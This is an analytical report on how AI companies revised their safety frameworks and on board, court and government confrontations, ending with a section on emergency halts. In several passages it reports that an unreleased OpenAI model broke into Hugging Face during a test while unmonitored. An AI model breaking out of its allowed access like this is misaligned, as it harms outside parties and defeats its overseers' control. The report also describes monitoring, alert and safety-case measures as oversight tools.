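| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation; extended safety reviews to some internal uses | Tighter | Explanatory post |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Dropped its unilateral commitment to pause; added risk reports and public safety goals | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting | Argument about competition |
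| Apr 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 and 3.2 | Clarified that it may still choose to pause; gave the trust more oversight | Tighter | Changelog |
| May and Jul 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 and 3.4 | Redefined two thresholds; let fewer staff see unredacted reports; required disclosure of redactions | Mixed | Changelog |
| Aug to Nov 2026 | OpenAI's rewrite | Required monitoring of its strongest models during training; introduced safety cases and reviews before wider use | Tighter | Account of two events |

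Anthropic's 2024 revision is the best-documented case of a company changing its rules in response to experience. Anthropic compared its conduct with version 1.0 of its policy and reported four shortfalls. It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It changed the tasks in one test without updating the policy. Some of its tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy described.

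Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing deadline from three months to six, because the shorter one had made teams test often instead of improving their methods. The reason is believable, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the shortfalls. But missing a deadline by three days doesn't show that the company needed three more months, and Anthropic published no comparison of rushed and unrushed tests.

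The May 2025 revision is harder to read as learning. Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that biological attacks were more likely to come from many users bypassing a model's safeguards than from theft of the model, and that few employees could steal it. The argument may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

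Small changes to a definition can also have large effects. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress reaches twice its usual pace, plausibly because of automation. In July 2026, it specified that this second test measures only the overall pace. If AI tools just made up for a slowdown elsewhere, the test would not be met, even if progress would have been far slower without them.

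Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which has proved hard to define. But the company must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers a model past this threshold and omits information that matters for judging the risk. A narrower threshold can therefore delay when a review becomes compulsory.

Larger changes don't always come with more detailed explanations. Anthropic's changelog gives five numbered explanations for the modest revision of July 2026. Its entry for version 3.0, the complete rewrite in February, is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate post. The company's website offers marked-up comparisons for several minor versions but none for version 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but without one, readers have to compare the two documents themselves to find which commitments were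 removed.

Both companies have also separated their voluntary frameworks from the documents they write to satisfy the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's and Europe's rules. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic deals with California's definitions in separate compliance documents. The legal duty to justify a change may apply only to the compliance documents. If so, a company could drop a voluntary promise without being legally required to explain why.

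### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI governance documents, summarizes it as limiting the development or deployment of models based on their level of risk. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, made those limits depend partly on what other companies do.

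Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High model would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical model would create a new kind of route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

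The new clause covers a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
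- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause is based on marginal risk, the harm that one company's model adds to what would happen anyway. If a rival's chatbot will help anyone make a pathogen, a terrorist can use it when ChatGPT refuses. OpenAI's safeguard then prevents less harm than before but still inconveniences biologists with legitimate questions.

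The conditions offer some protection. Fear that a rival might act isn't enough for OpenAI to lower a safeguard, and the company must make any use of the clause public, so outsiders could challenge it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions the clause prominently, although the framework's change log describes it as clarifying a focus on marginal risk.

However, the last condition ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer that has a dangerous model. If a rival let anyone download a High model and users quickly stripped out its safeguards, almost any protection would be stronger. OpenAI would still have to judge that its own change added no meaningful risk, but this is easy to argue once the capability is freely available. If several developers had similar clauses, one reckless release could permit all of them to relax their safeguards until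 they were only slightly stronger than the least careful developer's. The clauses would therefore slow a competitive decline in safeguards without preventing it.

A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments," including models from other companies. The framework doesn't attach the clause's conditions to that judgment. The group could find a weaker safeguard sufficient because similar models were already available, and OpenAI might regard this as applying its standard, not lowering it. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasons for deploying a model, so an attentive reader might notice if this happened.

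Google DeepMind had made a similar move two months earlier, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's and has no comparable list of conditions.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

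Until February 2026, Anthropic had a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to wait, whatever its rivals were doing. Many people took this as a promise to stop, although Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

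Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, replaced this promise with two sets of measures. One contains Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what competitors do. The other contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. For example, it recommends requiring the developer of a model able to automate AI research to make a strong argument that even a state-backed team couldn't steal or misuse the model. Anthropic's own plan for models with that capability includes ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its internal AI development, and published risk reports.

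Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which each party does what makes sense for itself and all end up worse off. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, which could make the world less safe.

Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It gave up its commitment based on a forecast, whereas OpenAI's clause requires OpenAI to identify a rival's actual system before it lowers a safeguard. Anthropic could have kept its commitment and added an exception for a confirmed case, as OpenAI did.

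Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a model past the automated research threshold, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary. If several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the case most people worry about, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

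The new version also has a safeguard that the old promise lacked. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The trust can therefore veto a report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals would do the same thing anyway, which is probably the most tempting argument a company can make. But the board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy, so it could remove the veto without the trust's consent, the same weakness that Suber's see-saw exploits.

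GovAI gives Anthropic's rewrite qualified support. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, and it hopes other companies will copy the risk reports. It also worries that they will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate compensating measures. It thinks whether the rewrite does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

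The first part of that judgment is strong if Anthropic would have broken its promise under pressure. A false promise is worse than none, because governments and the public may rely on it. But nobody had seen Anthropic break its promise. Anthropic now also excludes the case in which a commitment to stop when others don't is most valuable. If every careful developer concludes that it can't stop first, none will stop, and each can cite the others as its reason.

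A pause by a small company would hardly affect the pace of the industry, but by late 2026 Anthropic had some of the strongest models in the world. If it had paused, it might have taken pressure off its rivals or persuaded a government to act. It might also have let a competitor take the lead. Anthropic's argument depends on that risk outweighing the possible benefits, and the company has not published an estimate of either.

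Seven months after the rewrite, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, but that this does not mean halting training. His plan follows the same division as the February policy. Anthropic would on its own give outside evaluators employee-like access, while limits on the rate of progress would require the industry to coordinate, with government support for some steps. The access was a burdensome step that rivals had not matched, so Anthropic still makes some unilateral commitments, although competition has stopped it from promising to fall behind.

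On 18 November 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement criticizes Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organizers cite the dropped commitments to pause. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026), reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

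The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should have done in February. Their statement is good evidence that Anthropic has lost trust among informed people. It can't show whether the old promise would have made anyone safer, since that depends on what Anthropic and its rivals would have done when the time came to keep it.

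### OpenAI's rewrite of 2026

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI also promised to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework. Constantin (2026) gives two reasons in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had found that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold. With suitable tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them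 without a person guiding each step.

Version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework required adequate safeguards for a Critical model but let the company write the standard for them later. The promise to halt was weaker than it looked, because OpenAI could end a halt by finishing that standard. OpenAI did pause some training in August, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it moved resources toward safety.

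OpenAI's first concrete change was to require automated monitoring during all reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on models at least as capable as one called Sol. It had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The new system samples every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost, which is some evidence that OpenAI did not adopt it only to look careful.

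On 28 September, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The company was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules.

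In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how these practices fit together. The company contains models in closed test environments during research, tests and monitors them when staff begin to use them, and adds protection against misuse when the public gets access. A model has to pass a review before moving to each new stage. Version 2 focused on releases, and covered purely internal use mainly for AI agents that were a substantial advance on earlier ones. The reviews therefore let OpenAI stop a model months earlier than Version 2 usually did.

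This is the clearest example on record of a company tightening its framework, and it followed a failure that the old rules had not prevented. The rewrite was also convenient for OpenAI, which had reached a level at which its framework required it to stop until it wrote new rules. The quality of the safety cases will matter more than their existence. If the team that wants to continue a training run writes the case, and executives who want the same thing approve it, the review might produce little more than paperwork.

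### What a study of twelve frameworks found

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from good risk management practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

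The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic came first overall with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the sample's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Governance had the widest gap between typical and best practice. This group covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them, as well as audit, board oversight, company culture and transparency. The median score was 20%, but a company that combined its peers' best practices would have reached 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow established governance models from other industries, whereas some methods of analyzing AI risk don't exist yet. If so, companies have less excuse for neglecting governance than the harder technical problems.

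The twelve companies' frameworks mostly lacked independent oversight. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many frameworks also left it unclear who makes final decisions or can veto them, so a reader couldn't tell whether a board could stop a release.

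Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from backsliding unless a company publishes a change log with reasons. Several companies measure their risks against those of competitors, which could let standards fall together. The frameworks often hedge the most important actions, including a pause, with phrases such as "may consider".

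The scores have limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. The team assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring required some subjective judgment. Three of the study's authors also helped write the risk management proposal that the criteria are based on. A critic might object that a nuclear plant, whose design hardly changes for decades, is a poor model for software that changes every few months. The scores are also out of date for the two best-known frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since rewritten theirs.

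The scores are based on companies' documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents suggest. OpenAI's framework listed monitoring of AI agents as a possible safeguard in 2025, but the company was not monitoring the model that escaped in 2026. Anthropic's tests fell short of its policy in 2024, which a reader couldn't have learned from the policy alone. Anthropic also offered evaluators employee-like access, which its framework did not require.

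A framework's text also can't show how it is staffed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If the report is correct, the team that applied the framework was broken up while the framework's wording, and any score based on it, stayed the same.

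### Learning from experience or yielding to competition

The companies describe most of their revisions as lessons from experience, while critics say the companies are giving up promises as they become harder to keep. Both accounts are partly true, and they fit different revisions.

Learning is the better explanation for a change when the new rule addresses something observable that had already happened. OpenAI's monitoring requirement fits, since an unmonitored model escaped and the company then paid to monitor similar ones. Anthropic's 2024 revision partly fits, because the company reported specific problems with its tests. OpenAI also stopped judging safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model, a method it now calls flawed. A model that refuses to answer will score badly on such a test, but the low score is little evidence of what an attacker could get from the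 model by getting around the refusals.

Anthropic itself gives competition as the reason for its February 2026 change, so there is little dispute about the motive. The remaining disagreement is over whether the change was right, which depends on how rivals would respond if one company paused alone. OpenAI's clause and Google's warning of early 2025 also refer openly to competitors. Within about a year, all three companies had made important protections depend on one another's behavior. The order of events is consistent with the companies reaching the same conclusion independently, and also with each finding it easier to relax its protections once another had done so.

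Timing can help distinguish the two accounts, since a company that is learning should change its rules when evidence arrives, while one that is giving way will tend to change them when a rule is about to delay a product. The exclusion of insiders in May 2025 fits the second pattern, though one case could be a coincidence. A proper test would compare the dates of many revisions with internal test results and release schedules, which companies mostly keep private.

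When a safeguard proves useless, the natural response is to replace it with a better one against the same danger. Anthropic dropped a promise that would have limited what it could do with its models, but its 2026 additions mostly help people see risks, through reports, briefings and outside review. Better information could eventually lead to restraint if the board or the trust acts on it, but it isn't a direct substitute for that limit.

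The public record includes the amendments that companies adopted but not the ones they rejected, and outsiders cannot correct for this bias. A board may have refused several requests to loosen a rule, which would be strong evidence of independence, or it may have quickly approved every request. Minutes, earlier drafts and testimony from directors or staff would show which happened. The three companies also compete in the same market, so there is no similar developer free of commercial pressure whose revisions could be compared with theirs.

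Some promises now in force will provide better evidence than past amendments do of whether companies change their frameworks because of what they have learned. OpenAI's monitoring is expensive, and a rival may soon train a similar model without it. If OpenAI keeps the monitoring, or drops it only after showing that a cheaper method catches as much, the case that it is learning from experience will be stronger. Anthropic has promised to delay if it has a model that can automate AI research and a clear lead over everyone else, though delaying would use up some of that lead. If it instead rewrote the promise shortly before a model reached that capability, it would be hard to believe that experience was the reason.

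## Cases in which a board, court or outside panel confronted a company

AI developers usually change their rules without anyone trying to stop them, so open confrontations are rare. The best-known one was at OpenAI in November 2023, when directors with clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, did so but had to accept his return within days.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

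In 2023 a nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI's business. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever sat on the board with three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat. Four directors could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no power to remove directors.

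Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman on Friday 17 November. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reconstructs the next five days. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Brockman, who was not at the meeting, lost his position as chair and quit the same day. By his account, the only manager who knew beforehand was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board made interim chief executive. The board said in its announcement that it had "the utmost confidence" in her (TheWrap, *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*). Microsoft also said it remained committed to Murati and her team (O'Brien, 2023, Associated Press).

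Murati, however, campaigned for Altman and Brockman to return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Murati's name came first. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone.

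Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back, but not their board seats. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, whom the employees had asked for, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him to form the new board.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Stokel-Walker notes that the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman then rejoined the board. The summary doesn't settle whether he deserved to be dismissed, because outsiders can't check it against the evidence and the directors who commissioned the review held their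 seats under the deal that brought him back.

### Why the board lost

Three of the board's four remaining members gave up their seats in a negotiation, without a court or shareholder overruling the board. They did so because they had the legal power to decide whether Altman kept his job, but didn't control the staff and computing power the company depended on. Employees could leave, and Microsoft supplied much of the computing power.

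A mass resignation is normally hard to organize, since each person risks a salary and can't be sure others will follow. Microsoft's offer of jobs removed the risk to salaries, and a letter with nearly 670 signatures greatly reduced the risk of leaving alone. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

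The directors could have refused and let the employees leave. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission." But Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's technology, so the same people would probably have continued the same work there, without a nonprofit board overseeing them.

The board also never made its case in public, although it had material about Altman's conduct. In a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever later testified that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo on the subject, relying heavily on screenshots from Murati. After the memo, Sutskever and Murati had also both signed the letter calling for Altman's return. The directors may have stayed quiet on legal advice or to protect their sources, but employees had to choose between a chief executive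 they knew and an accusation without details. It is unclear whether the details would have changed many employees' minds, given what they stood to lose, but the details might at least have satisfied Shear, whom the board had chosen.

Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. A company could not abolish such a committee, but employees could still leave over its decisions. The committee might do better with the power to block a release than with the power to dismiss the chief executive. Employees might accept a blocked release because it threatens fewer careers than the removal of a popular chief executive. The 2023 crisis at OpenAI is poor evidence for this because the dispute was about Altman, not about a model.

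### Advisory panels at Google and Axon

Unlike OpenAI's directors, members of a company's advisory panel usually have no legal right to their seats, and the company can ignore their recommendations.

Google announced an eight-member external council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

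The council never challenged Google, so its fate doesn't show how Google would have treated unwelcome advice. Google's employees had more influence over the council than it had over the company. The case does show that a company with the power to end a panel at will can do so even when the panel has done very little.

Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, kept its ethics board for much longer. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against letting the police try Taser-armed drones, even on a limited basis. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Over the next few days, nine of the twelve members resigned and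 Axon paused the project.

The members had no vote on Axon's products and no money to withhold. Their resignations mattered because Axon had used the board as evidence that it took ethics seriously, and nine people leaving at once was news. But the members who resigned gave up any say over what Axon did after the pause, and the company lost the advisers most willing to object.

### Meta's Oversight Board

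Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board protections that the panels at Google and Axon lacked. The board reviews individual decisions to remove or keep posts, and Meta has to carry out its rulings. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) counts more than 200 such cases. In one, Meta removed an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities and restored it after the board overruled the removal.

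Meta funds the board through a trust. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by one of the board's founding members, acknowledges that Meta is still the trust's only contributor. The trust makes it harder for Meta to cut off funds in response to a ruling it dislikes, but the board will eventually need more money from Meta. Meta also chose many of the first members, though the board now recruits its own.

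The board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but each has little effect on Meta, since users publish billions of items a day. On the rules themselves, the board can only make recommendations. It has made more than 300, and by the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part. This suggests that Meta listens, but the figure combines full and partial adoption and doesn't show how many of the changes Meta would have made anyway. Meta went ahead with cutting back its content moderation even though the founding member publicly denounced the decision.

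Yoshino and Lemos, who are members of the Oversight Board, recommend a similar body for AI developers. Its funding would be irrevocable, and its members would serve fixed, staggered terms and could be removed only for cause. They also want it to apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience. The Oversight Board applies international human rights law, which Meta has no power to amend.

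These are sensible protections, and the board's survival is some evidence that they work. But the nearest equivalent to a ruling on a post would be a ruling on a model, and blocking a model could cost a developer billions of dollars. Meta's willingness to restore a video is weak evidence that a developer would accept such a loss. The accounts of the board's success come from its own members, who know it well but have a stake in its reputation.

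### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

A company can't dissolve a court or cut its funding. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years, and first sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for private gain, and Microsoft of helping them. The case was potentially the largest test yet of whether a court would hold an AI developer to its founding purpose.

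The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. She dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) points out that the jurors never ruled on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, so the verdict does not show whether OpenAI kept its promises.

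Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, and the parties disagreed about when that period began, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports. OpenAI argued that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created its for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the cap on investors' profits. The judge had twice refused to end the case early because when the period began was a question of fact.

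Gradual change is hard for any court to police. A plaintiff who sues over the first small step may be unable to show much harm, but waiting until the harm is obvious may be too late. A company that changes its structure in stages can benefit from this without intending to.

Musk, the plaintiff, was also a competitor of OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* mentions another defense, which the jury did not reach, that Musk had tried to hire away OpenAI's employees to build a rival. A person with a selfish motive can still have a good case, but few people without a commercial interest could pay for a lawsuit of this size. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had obtained binding commitments from OpenAI in October 2025, months before the trial. Musk's suit did not change OpenAI's structure, but it put evidence on the record, including Sutskever's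 account of his memo.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's usage limits

In 2026 Anthropic came under outside pressure to loosen its rules. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible.

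On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise the department would label the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

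Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures after 17 days and ruled against the government on most claims on 27 August. She found that it had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing, and had stretched a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. Anthropic's two limits were contractual promises that it had no technical means to enforce. The department was still free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

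The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the other statute and reached the opposite result. It refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the legal definition of a supply chain risk (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

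On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

The department's supporters have a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. An officer in a crisis shouldn't have to wait for a company to grant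 one. An elected government also has a better claim than a company's executives to decide how a country fights.

That is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. Anthropic's lawyer made the same point to the appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But the measures also pushed other businesses to withdraw their money. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A government could use the same method against any safeguard it disliked, so a body that a company can't control won't necessarily make it more careful.

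Anthropic kept its two limits despite government pressure. It could withstand the consequences, but a smaller developer might have given in. On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, however, Anthropic yielded to pressure from its rivals and dropped its promise to pause even if they did not.

The courts were much more useful to Anthropic than to Musk. Anthropic could point to a specific order and an immediate loss, and it sued within two weeks. People endangered by a weakened safeguard may not learn of it for months, and may be unable to show any loss until they are harmed. Courts may therefore protect a developer from the government better than they protect the public from a developer.

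### Who had leverage, and what six cases can show

| Case | Who could remove whom | Who held the information | Who could leave or withhold money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board | Directors could remove Altman; investors could not remove directors | Directors and a few executives | Employees could leave; Microsoft could hire them and supplied computing power |
| Google's council | Google could dissolve it | Google | Members could leave |
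| Axon's ethics board | Axon could dissolve it | Axon, which consulted the board on some plans | Members could leave |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The board recruits its own members | Mostly Meta | Meta could decline to add to the trust |
| Musk v. OpenAI | Musk could remove nobody | OpenAI, until the lawsuit forced disclosure | Musk had stopped donating years earlier |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Neither could remove the other's leaders | Anthropic knew the model; the department knew how it used it | The department could stop buying and press contractors to do the same |

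The power to remove people was a poor guide to who would prevail. OpenAI's board had that power but lost, and Axon's advisers had more effect by resigning than by voting. Before relying on a board's legal powers, it would be useful to know who can leave and where they can go. But these six disputes differ in too many ways to show how much any single factor matters.

These cases are also famous, and choosing cases by fame biases the sample. Suppose that boards win 80 of every 100 disputes with executives, and that the press learns of every defeat but only one victory in twenty. The public would hear of 20 defeats and four victories, so boards would appear to lose five disputes in six. These numbers are invented, but the bias is probably real, because a chief executive who drops a plan after a director objects has no reason to announce it. Axon's decision on face recognition is known mainly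 because the company's ethics board published a report.

Even the minutes of every board meeting would understate the board's influence, because an executive who expects the board to refuse a request may never make it. The minutes could also overstate that influence if executives took only the easy questions to the board and decided the hard ones themselves.

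## Cases of emergency halts and how the power to halt is set up

The dispute over Sam Altman lasted five days, during which nobody outside OpenAI was in danger. A model that has escaped its test environment can do harm within minutes, so stopping it requires faster procedures than a board has, usually carried out by more junior people. METR lists commitments to halt development among the common elements of developers' safety frameworks. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused work on its strongest models, and a US government order led Anthropic to take two models offline.

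### Who can stop a model

At OpenAI, the people closest to the work can stop a training run or a test. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an automated monitor that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue. The rules described there don't specify whether one team may stop a run while the other two object.

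A developer can also stop its own staff from using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for very long tasks and given to some of its staff. OpenAI withdrew access after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. It then built new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

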